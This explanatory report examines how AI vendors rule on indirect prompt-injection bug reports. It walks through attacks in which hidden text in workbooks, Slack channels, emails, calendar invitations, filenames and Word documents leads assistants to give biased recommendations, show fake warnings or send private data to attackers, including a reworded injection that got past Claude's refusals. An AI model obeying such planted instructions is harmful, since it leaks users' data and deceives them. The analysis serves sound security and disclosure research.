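Google's awards also depend on the product. The top tier includes Search, the Gemini app and the core Workspace applications, which presumably include Sheets. In that tier, Google pays up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that modifies a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. Bonuses for outstanding reports can raise the total to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

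Google pays more for unauthorised changes than for data theft, whereas Microsoft rated the Outlook flaw's impact as high on confidentiality and low on integrity. According to heise, Google's higher award applies only if the change compromises the victim's security or does something else undesirable to the victim's account or data. Overwriting a growth assumption in a workbook might qualify, but giving the wrong growth rate in the assistant's chat panel probably wouldn't.

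Google wants content problems reported through the feedback function in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this function records details such as the user's context and the model version. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and train the model not to repeat it.

This is sensible for ordinary errors. An assistant can get a total wrong without any attack, and rewarding every report of a wrong answer would give the security team too many to review. But a feedback button only helps if the user notices the error, and the buyer who believes that A is cheaper has no reason to press it. A researcher who can show the hidden row, and a correct answer from a copy without that row, has evidence of an attack that most feedback reports lack.

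Until 2025, Google handled its AI reports under a programme for abuse. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A vulnerability requires a fix, but an abuse risk is often inherent to a useful feature, so Google may keep the feature and add protections against exploitation at scale. This category fits an assistant that reads other people's files well, and it lets a vendor accept responsibility for a problem without promising to eliminate it.

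Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* presents the separate programme as a way to give researchers more clarity. The programme combines the old abuse awards with those for security flaws. A single panel now considers both and issues the higher award, so researchers no longer have to work out which kind of problem they have found.

### Warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI

PromptArmor's reports on Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Google Sheets include no formal classification by Anthropic or OpenAI, so they don't show how either company would apply its bounty terms to a hidden instruction in a workbook. But they give some evidence of how the companies described the risk to customers.

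Anthropic had warned customers on its help page about leaks and altered records before PromptArmor's demonstration. A researcher can cite such a warning as proof that the company knew of the weakness, while the company can cite it as proof that the behaviour was expected and the user took the risk.

PromptArmor found no such warning in OpenAI's documentation for its Google Sheets add-on, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that users had accepted the risk. But the lack of a warning doesn't by itself make the behaviour a vulnerability, and adding one wouldn't stop the script.

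Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded vulnerabilities that the company addresses only by updating a product's documentation. Under this wording, such a problem can still be a vulnerability, but it earns no award. A vendor's choice of remedy can therefore affect whether it has to pay.

### What OWASP, CWE and CVE decide

Researchers often support a report by citing OWASP's 2025 list, which ranks prompt injection among the top risks for applications built on language models. The list is general guidance for developers and does not assess specific products such as Copilot or Claude for Excel, so a vendor can agree with the ranking and still reject a particular report. For example, an assistant that reads one untrusted file and can only produce a summary is exposed to prompt injection, but a security team might reasonably decide that nothing in the report crosses a security boundary.

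The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of flaw, such as command injection and cross-site scripting. A CWE label describes the kind of mistake behind a vulnerability, but not how much damage it caused or whether anyone has confirmed it. By labelling the Outlook flaw as command injection, Microsoft told other security teams that outside text had acted as a command. The Excel flaw CVE-2026-26144 has a cross-site scripting label, which indicates a different mistake, although Copilot could leak data in both cases.

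Someone has to decide that a particular product has a vulnerability before anyone assigns a CVE, and vendors often decide this for their own products. No one can tell from OWASP's list whether a wrong total came from a weakness in the product or from the model's ordinary unreliability.

A CVE also doesn't mean that customers have to act. EchoLeak and the Outlook flaw both have one, but only the Outlook fix required customers to do anything. A missing CVE is weak evidence too, because the vendor may have rejected the report or fixed a hosted service without a public notice, or nobody may have asked for an identifier.

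### Unpaid reports and fixes

A bounty's scope determines which reports a vendor will pay for. Vendors exclude some flaws because they already intend to fix them. Both Microsoft programmes exclude types of flaw for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations", along with flaws already public. Paying for every new wording of a known injection would be expensive and might teach the company little.

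Willison (2025) notes that Google's bounty page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its AI programming tool. Researchers could not earn a bounty for reporting them. The exclusion did not mean that Google considered the issues harmless, since it was working on fixes.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes Google's internal catalogue of attacks, which come from bounty reports, Google's own testers, and published sources. Staff reproduce each new vulnerability, check for duplicates, record its technique and impact, and assign it to a team.

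The team may then add a quick rule, such as blocking a certain kind of web address or asking the user for confirmation. Google also generates variants of the attack to retrain its filters and the Gemini model, then tests the product with and without the new defence. A single unpaid report could therefore influence several layers of protection. Gavish doesn't say how many catalogued attacks still work, so it's unclear how completely these measures succeed.

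In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explains that researchers who want a reward must give it time to fix a problem before they publish, but adds that "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers don't have that incentive to wait if a report can't earn a reward, so a vendor that wants more time for an excluded problem has to persuade them in some other way, for instance by confirming that a fix is coming.

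### The supplier's workbook

The buyer's workbook can be used to compare these rules. As before, supplier A quotes €41,200 and supplier B quotes €39,800, and a hidden row on A's sheet contains an instruction for AI assistants. Suppose a researcher shows that the instruction can have three effects:

- The assistant recommends A as the cheaper supplier.
- The assistant writes a formula that sends B's total to A.
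- The assistant runs a script, without asking, that opens the buyer's other workbooks.

The table covers a case in which the script only reads the other workbooks and sends nothing out, and each effect disappears when the researcher deletes the hidden row. "Stated" means the vendor's text covers the effect directly, "inferred" means applying the text to the effect takes some interpretation, and "silent" means the text doesn't address the effect.

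| Text | Wrong recommendation | Formula that sends B's total | Script that reads other workbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI severity ratings | Stated as an effect, but silent on severity | Stated: Critical without user interaction, Important with a click | Inferred: a privileged action, so probably Critical |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, February–March 2026 | Inferred: no award, because the content is merely inaccurate | Inferred: award of up to $8,000 as inference manipulation, or more as command injection | Inferred: eligible on the same terms |
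| Google's 2025 programme, as SecurityWeek describes it | Inferred: a content problem for product feedback | Stated: in scope as a leak without approval | Silent on reading alone |
| Anthropic's help page for Claude for Excel, October 2025 | Silent on biased advice, though it warns of altered records | Stated as a known risk, but silent on classification | Silent, since the add-in couldn't open other workbooks |
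| OpenAI's documentation for its Google Sheets add-on, as PromptArmor describes it | Silent on injection | Silent on injection | Silent on privileged scripts |

The Anthropic and OpenAI entries cover what those companies told customers, so they can't be used to predict a bounty decision. The Microsoft and Google entries are the most certain for the formula, because both companies name data theft as a security effect.

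The formula also changes the buyer's workbook, which might qualify for Google's higher award of $20,000. If the prompt showed only that the assistant wanted to change a cell, the buyer did not approve the disclosure of B's price, though a vendor might object that she approved the edit. Google's phrase "without user approval", as SecurityWeek reports it, should therefore apply unless the prompt told her what data would be sent and where.

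The script is harder to classify if nothing leaves the buyer's account. Microsoft's category of privileged actions can still cover it, because supplier A has no right to open the buyer's other files. SecurityWeek lists Google's published effects as changes, leaks and unauthorised use of server-side features, so reading alone might not qualify. A researcher could strengthen the report by showing that the script can also edit a file or send one out. It can probably do both if it runs with the buyer's full permissions, as the script in the ChatGPT case did.

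Both companies' current rules rate the type of effect, and the wrong recommendation gets the least attention under them, although it may cost the buyer more than the leak. If she believes the recommendation and chooses A, she pays €1,400 too much. If A instead learns B's total and lowers its quote to €39,700, she pays €100 less than B would have charged, and B loses the sale. She has still disclosed B's confidential price, and in another case the stolen figure could be far more valuable.

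One practical argument for rating by type is that a security team can verify that B's total reached an outside server, but would have to investigate the buyer's business to estimate what a bad recommendation cost her. Another is that a leak is never the intended result, whereas assistants often give mistaken recommendations. These are reasons to ask for stronger evidence of a wrong answer, such as repeated runs with and without the hidden row, but not to treat a proven attack as an ordinary mistake.

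If a researcher reports all three effects together, the vendor will probably respond because of the formula or the script. The vendor could then fix those two and close the case, even though the hidden row could still make the assistant recommend A.

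## Reports that vendors called intended behaviour or out of scope

A vendor that rejects a report about hidden text usually gives the researcher a short reason. "Out of scope" may mean only that the vendor won't pay a bounty. For example, Microsoft fixed the Copilot leak that Adam Logue reported, although its bounty program didn't cover the product. In other cases, the vendor has denied that there was a security flaw. How to check such a ruling depends on the reason given. A researcher can use two test accounts to check a claim that no private data leaked, but would need a user study to check a claim that an attack adds no risk beyond ordinary phishing.

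### Intended behaviour

Slack AI answers questions about a company's messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. It searches the user's private channels and all of the company's public channels, including those the user has never joined.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack from August 2024. An employee keeps an API key, which works like a password for a program, in a private channel with no other members. An attacker with an account in the same company's Slack creates a public channel and posts an instruction there. When the employee asks Slack AI for her key, the search adds both the key and the attacker's instruction to the context. Slack AI then shows her what looks like an error message, with a link to log in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

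The answer cited only the employee's own channel, and the attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results, so an employee who wondered about the error would have had trouble finding its cause.

PromptArmor reported the attack on 14 August. Five days later, Slack ruled that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information the user asked for in PromptArmor's first video was in a public channel, which every workspace member could search, and called this "intended behavior."

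PromptArmor's complaint was about a key in a private channel. If the secret in the video really was public, the video didn't show a leak, and Slack had good reason to ask for better evidence. Searching public channels is also a large part of what Slack AI is for, but that doesn't mean Slack intends a public message to make the assistant send a stranger a key from a private channel.

The dispute was therefore about whether the attacker could already read the key. A researcher can settle this by searching for the key from the attacker's account before the attack and checking the attacker's server log afterwards. In PromptArmor's published version, the key was in a private channel that the attacker couldn't open.

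PromptArmor published on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* interpreted Slack's response as a reversal, but noted that Slack didn't mention exfiltration. Willison (2024) thought the original ruling showed that Slack did not yet understand the problem, but PromptArmor credited Slack's security team with replying promptly and making a real attempt to understand it.

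Google gave the same reason a month later. Martin and Yeung (2024), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested Gemini in Gmail, Slides and Drive for *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*. In Gmail, white text in an email made Gemini's side panel tell the user that her password had been compromised and that she should change it at an address resembling Google's. In Slides, text in the speaker notes made Gemini replace its summary of a presentation with a poem built around pop song lyrics. Google marked the Gmail ticket "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". It told the researchers that it already knew about the Slides problem and also classified it as intended.

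Google didn't design Gemini to summarise presentations as song lyrics, so "intended behaviour" probably means that Google wants Gemini to read the whole email or presentation and accepts that some authors will abuse this. On that view, the Gmail attack is ordinary phishing. Anyone can send an email with a false password warning in plain black text, and the demonstrated attack didn't take any data out of the user's account or change anything in it.

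However, the user who opened this email saw a harmless message. The warning appeared in Google's own panel, where she could easily take it for a warning from Google. Martin and Yeung didn't measure whether people follow a false warning more often in the panel than in an email. If they don't, the attack adds little to ordinary phishing, but if they follow it much more often, Gemini is making the attacker more credible. Martin and Yeung also didn't test whether Gmail's phishing filter would have blocked the same warning in visible text.

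The behaviour in their Drive test is harder to describe as intended. They put two documents in one account and asked for a summary of the first, and Gemini produced the output requested in the second. They also got an injection to work through a file shared from another account. It is less clear from that test whether a stranger's shared file could alter the summary of a document the user wrote.

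Google now tells Workspace customers that prompt injection is a security threat to AI tools, and that attackers may carry it out by sharing malicious content with a user. This wording differs from the 2024 tickets but doesn't reverse them. A false warning in a side panel might still count as a content problem under Google's current bounty rules.

### Deceiving the user

Google gave a more specific reason in 2025, when the security company FireTail reported that Gemini would read invisible Unicode characters. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes a demonstration in which an attacker sends a calendar invitation. Its title looks like "Meeting" on the screen but also contains characters that Gemini receives and the user can't see. Gemini may then tell the user something about the event that differs from what the calendar shows.

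Cyber Security News describes a similar attack that uses a product review. Shoppers see only praise for a phone, but the review also contains invisible text advertising a fraudulent shop. An assistant that summarises the reviews may repeat the advertisement.

FireTail reported the problem on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" response. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google said the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person into doing what the attacker wants.

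An attacker could also put false details in a visible invitation, and email providers don't issue a security patch for every deceptive message. But a careful user can protect herself from visible false details by checking the sender, the link or the wording. In FireTail's demonstration, she would find nothing wrong with the invitation, which may make her trust Gemini's version more.

The word "only" is accurate if a person has to act before any harm occurs, but not if Gemini can act on the invisible text itself, for instance by sending a message or changing an appointment. Google seems to accept this distinction, since its October 2025 bounty programme covers a manipulated calendar entry that opens a victim's smart shutters. Deciding the FireTail case would require testing whether the invisible characters can trigger any of Gemini's usual tools without the user's agreement.

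FireTail also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Removing invisible characters is therefore practical for at least some vendors. It would be worthwhile even if some attackers switched to white text, and whether or not Google calls the problem a vulnerability. The press reports don't mention any later change in Google's position.

### No security boundary crossed

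In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell disclosed four problems in Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as saying that the problems "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet that summarised BleepingComputer's article on the dispute, Microsoft said a report can be out of scope if no security boundary was crossed, the effect is limited to the researcher's own environment, or the exposed information is of little value to an attacker.

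Most of Russell's findings have little to do with indirect injection. In TecnetOne's summary, only the exposure of Copilot's system prompt involves it, and direct injection could also expose the prompt. The other findings were that a user could get a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by re-encoding it, and could run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

Microsoft has a good argument about all of these. A user who gets a forbidden file into her own session hasn't obtained anyone else's data. An isolated environment exists so that commands can run safely. TecnetOne reports OWASP's view that exposing the system prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself. Exposure becomes serious if the prompt contains secrets or the developer relies on it to control access. An attacker can often work out the prompt's rules anyway by watching how the assistant behaves. Microsoft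 excludes attempts to leak the system prompt from its consumer Copilot bounty.

Russell replied that Claude rejected the same inputs, so Copilot's behaviour couldn't be an unavoidable limit of language models. This is evidence that Microsoft could have written better checks, and some other researchers also saw the problem as poor input validation. But Microsoft could improve many things in Copilot that don't endanger anyone, so to show a vulnerability, Russell would need evidence that this behaviour harms someone other than the person who causes it.

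The ruling could be overturned if the system prompt contained a password, if the upload filter also protected colleagues who later open the file, or if commands in the isolated environment could reach another customer's data or Microsoft's internal network. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft found no unauthorised access and no increase in anyone's privileges, and nothing from Russell in the published accounts contradicts this.

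Microsoft's reasoning is much weaker when a second person is involved. TecnetOne mentions an expert who described a Word document with an invisible prompt that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. If a stranger sent that document, the effect was not limited to the sender's own environment. The same is true of supplier A's hidden row.

### A folder the user had trusted

*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes an attack on an assistant inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. When a user asks a question, the assistant gives the model a list of the files in the open folder. Tenable put an instruction in one of the file names. When the user typed just a greeting, the model followed the instruction, read the file and ran a script that sent another file from the computer to an outside website. The attack did not work every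 time, and some steps required approval.

On 3 October 2025, Microsoft replied that the reported behaviour was not a vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, a feature that lets users tell the editor whether they trust a folder.

This position has considerable merit. A programming project consists largely of code that the user may run, and anyone who can add a file to the project could put malicious code in its setup script and wait for the user to run it. An attacker who can already do that gains less from an injection than supplier A, whose workbook was never supposed to run anything.

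Tenable pointed out that users of such agents may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script looks normal in many projects. A programmer may also trust a folder because she wants to edit its files, without expecting her assistant to treat a file name as an instruction when she says hello.

The first test is whether the attack works in a folder the user has marked as untrusted. If it does, Workspace Trust doesn't protect the user and Microsoft's reason fails. If it doesn't, the dispute is about what the user agreed to, and the main evidence is the wording of the trust dialogue and of each approval prompt. Tenable found that an attacker who plants fewer files needs the user to approve more actions, so the answer could differ between versions of the attack.

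Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October. Two days later, Microsoft said it was sharing the data with its engineers, but it did not change its ruling. Tenable states in its advisory that Microsoft will not release a solution.

Vendors of office software would find this argument harder to make. In PromptArmor's demonstration against Claude for Excel, Excel treated the workbook as trusted because the user had created it, even though she had pasted in a stranger's table. A decision to trust a file or folder applies to everything in it, including parts that other people wrote.

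### Model safety and the Claude file interface

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported a leak to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Claude had recently become able to make network requests from the isolated environment where it runs code. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited these requests to a short list of addresses. Package managers are services from which programmers download software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the list also included Anthropic's developer interface, through which customers can upload files to their accounts.

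In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asks Claude to analyse a document from an attacker. Instructions in the document make Claude look up the user's last conversation, save it as a file and upload it to Anthropic with the attacker's API key, which puts the file in the attacker's account. According to Anthropic's documentation, one upload can be as large as 30 MB. The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused the injection for some time before he found a version that worked.

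Anthropic closed the report after an hour, calling it "explicitly out of scope" under its policy. Rehberger says Anthropic also described it as a model safety issue. He disagreed, writing that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries.

Anthropic's first ruling had some basis, because the attack begins when the model follows instructions it should ignore, and better training can make that less likely. Anthropic had also warned users quite specifically in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and had advised them to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

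A simple way to decide between safety and security is to ask whether ordinary software could prevent the harm even if the model obeyed every instruction it read. Here it could, by enforcing Rehberger's suggestion that the isolated environment let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The attacker's key would then be useless even if Claude obeyed the document. The name of the default setting also suggested more protection than it gave, since a user would hardly expect "Package managers only" to permit uploads to a stranger's account.

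Anthropic reversed the ruling on 30 October. According to Rehberger, it confirmed that leaks of this kind were in scope, said it should not have closed the report, and blamed a problem in its process.

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same kind of upload still worked after the reversal. In its example, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files, then uploads a Word document from the internet. The document appears to be a Skill, a set of working instructions for Claude, but it also contains hidden text. Cowork sends the largest file it can find to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The stolen file is a loan document containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

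PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, a malicious guide for programmers made the more resistant Opus 4.5 send out customer records in the same way. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the vulnerability but hadn't fixed it.

Anthropic had warned Cowork users to avoid giving it access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. PromptArmor noted that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise suspicious actions. The warning shows that Anthropic took the risk seriously, but careful watching can't stop an upload that finishes before the user has read what the agent is doing.

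### What happened after the rulings

| Report | Vendor's first reason | Main effect shown | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Insufficient evidence, intended behaviour | Private key in a link | Patched one day after the ruling |
| Gemini for Workspace, 2024 | Intended behaviour | False warning, replaced summaries | No reversal reported |
| Gemini and invisible characters, 2025 | Only social engineering | Misleading calendar event | No reversal reported |
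| GitHub Copilot Chat, 2025 | Covered by Workspace Trust | Local file sent out | Data passed to engineers |
| Claude file interface, 2025 | Out of scope, model safety | Conversation sent out | Ruled in scope after five days, route still open in January 2026 |
| Russell's Copilot reports, 2026 | No security boundary crossed | System prompt and commands in the user's own session | No reversal reported |

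Both reversals came in cases where private data could reach an attacker. The two Gemini rulings concerned what the assistant told its user, and neither has been reported as reversed. This fits the vendors' written rules, under which a leak is much more likely than a misleading answer to count as a security problem. The Tenable case also involved a leak, but Microsoft could point to a trust setting and approvals.

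Publicity may also have contributed. Slack released its patch on the day PromptArmor published, and Rehberger added Anthropic's correction to his post as an update. A company may reverse a decision because the evidence has improved, a more senior employee has read the report, or customers have started asking questions. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### If no complete fix exists

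Vendors say they can't eliminate indirect injection. Microsoft (2025) writes that the risk exists whenever an attacker controls part of the input to a model trained to follow instructions. Gavish writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". One could conclude that a vendor learns nothing new from a report of injection, and that calling it a vulnerability would wrongly imply that the vendor can fix it.

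A vendor can reasonably classify a report as intended behaviour or out of scope if it shows only that a model obeyed an instruction in a file. If every such instruction counted as a separate vulnerability, every assistant would have an unlimited number of them, and customers would learn little from the list.

Most of the disputed reports showed more than a language model following injected instructions. Slack released a patch within a day without solving prompt injection. The check Rehberger proposed would work even if Claude followed every injected instruction. Three assistants resisted FireTail's invisible characters, although all three are built on language models that sometimes follow injected text.

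A vendor can count vulnerabilities by the route an attack uses rather than by the wording of the document. Suppose 100 researchers each submit a differently worded document that makes the assistant upload files to a stranger's account. Counted this way, the 100 reports demonstrate one vulnerability. The vendor can fix the upload route, close the other 99 reports as duplicates, and still acknowledge that the model remains easy to mislead.

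The vendor can't stop the supplier's biased recommendation by closing a separate route, and the same is true of the false figures in the Word attack. The lack of a complete fix is a reason for the vendor to promise less in such cases, but the result is still unintended.

### The user's decision to open the file

In several of these cases, the user did not choose to open a malicious file, though a vendor may argue that users accept the risk by making that choice. The Slack employee had never joined the attacker's channel and didn't need to know that it existed. Anyone can send a user a calendar invitation, or an email like the one in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot.

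The Cowork user who uploaded the document and the buyer who opened supplier A's workbook both chose to have an assistant read a file. Neither agreed to let the file's author direct the assistant, and neither could see that the author was trying to. Microsoft's severity ratings handle this sensibly for leaks, because requiring a click only lowers the rating.

The user's choice should count for more if she received a specific warning, understood what she was permitting and had a practical alternative. Someone who runs an unknown program after her computer warns her about it has accepted a good deal of risk. Analysts who work with outside spreadsheets and recruiters who read CVs have no practical alternative to opening them.

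### Wrong answers as ordinary errors

A vendor may prefer to treat a manipulated answer as one of the model's ordinary mistakes. Researchers can usually tell the two apart by comparing repeated runs with and without the hidden text. Suppose an assistant picks the wrong supplier in 5 per cent of runs with a clean workbook. A researcher adds a hidden row, asks the same question in 20 fresh sessions, and gets the wrong supplier 12 times. If the row had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of at least 12 errors would be about one in 50 billion. The Slides demonstration needed no statistics because a poem made from a particular song is clearly not an ordinary summarising error.

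Such a comparison proves that the text changed the answer, but the vendor can accept this and still deny that it is a security matter, because a false figure in a visible cell also changes the answer. The better reason to treat the hidden instruction differently is that someone chose the error. Ordinary mistakes may favour A one time and B another, and both harm a company that compares many quotes. An attacker's errors all favour the attacker, and he will aim them at the decisions worth the most to him.

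More reliable models could make this worse. If an assistant's ordinary answers are nearly always right, users will probably check fewer of them, and a planted error will be more likely to go unnoticed. The argument from ordinary error therefore gets weaker as users trust the assistant more.

A vendor can reasonably demand this kind of evidence before it investigates a wrong answer. Once a researcher supplies it, the vendor should explain why it considers the remaining harm acceptable, because "the model made a mistake" no longer adequately describes what happened.

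### Notice to customers

When a vendor classifies a report as intended behaviour, there is normally no CVE or advisory like the ones for EchoLeak. PromptArmor said it published the Slack attack so that users could change their settings. Administrators could restrict Slack AI's access to files, but they first had to know there was a reason to.

A vendor could answer that its documentation already warns customers, and that publishing details of an attack that still works also helps attackers. The strength of the first argument depends on how specific the warning is. Anthropic told users that Claude could leak data through its network access. A warning that the default setting allowed uploads to other people's accounts would have been more useful, because a company could then have turned network access off until Anthropic changed the setting.

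The second answer is weaker than it looks, because a researcher may publish within days of the vendor rejecting a report. Customers then learn about the problem from someone who may sell a competing product or a monitoring service, possibly before the vendor has prepared any advice. Tenable shared a draft of its advisory with Microsoft before publication, but not every researcher will do this.

Still, this argument supports telling customers about the behaviour and doesn't by itself show that it is a vulnerability. A vendor could keep its by-design decision and publish a short notice describing the behaviour, the data at risk and the setting that limits it. That would give customers most of what they need. Researchers would still object to the label and to losing the bounty, but those are smaller problems than leaving administrators unaware of a setting they could already change.

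### Why published disputes are a biased sample

The cases in the table are not a reliable basis for estimating how often vendors reject good reports. Researchers decide which rulings become public, and they are more likely to publish a ruling they consider wrong than one they accept.

A list of rejected reports leaves out the successful ones, which usually become public as accounts of a repaired flaw rather than as disputes. Embrace The Red says that many vendors have now had to patch leaks of the kind found in Copilot, and calls them one of the most common security vulnerabilities in AI applications.

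The public record can look the same for vendors that behave very differently. Suppose two vendors each receive 100 reports.

| | Vendor X | Vendor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reports rejected | 20 | 60 |
| Rejected reports that researchers publish | 10 | 10 |
| Reports accepted | 80 | 40 |
| Accepted reports that researchers publish | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, the public sees ten rejections and four acceptances, so nobody outside Vendor Y could tell that it rejected three times as many reports.

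Published rejections will also tend to be the least justified ones. If ten of vendor Y's 60 rejections were mistakes, researchers might publish six of those ten and only four of the 50 sound ones. Vendor Y would then appear to be wrong in six out of ten rejections, when the true rate is one in six. The published cases also leave out some mistakes, perhaps because the researcher gave up or accepted the vendor's explanation too readily.

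Commercial interests also affect which reports are publicised. PromptArmor, HiddenLayer, FireTail and Tenable are all security companies, and a dispute with Google or Microsoft attracts more attention than a routine fix. Their demonstrations can be accurate but unrepresentative of reports in general. Reports that never receive a ruling, such as PromptArmor's report to OpenAI about Google Sheets, can't be counted as accepted or rejected.

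Vendors could fix much of this by publishing how many injection reports they receive each year, how many they reject for each reason, and how many of those rejections they later reverse. Google, for instance, could say how many tickets it has marked as intended behaviour since 2024 without revealing any attack details.
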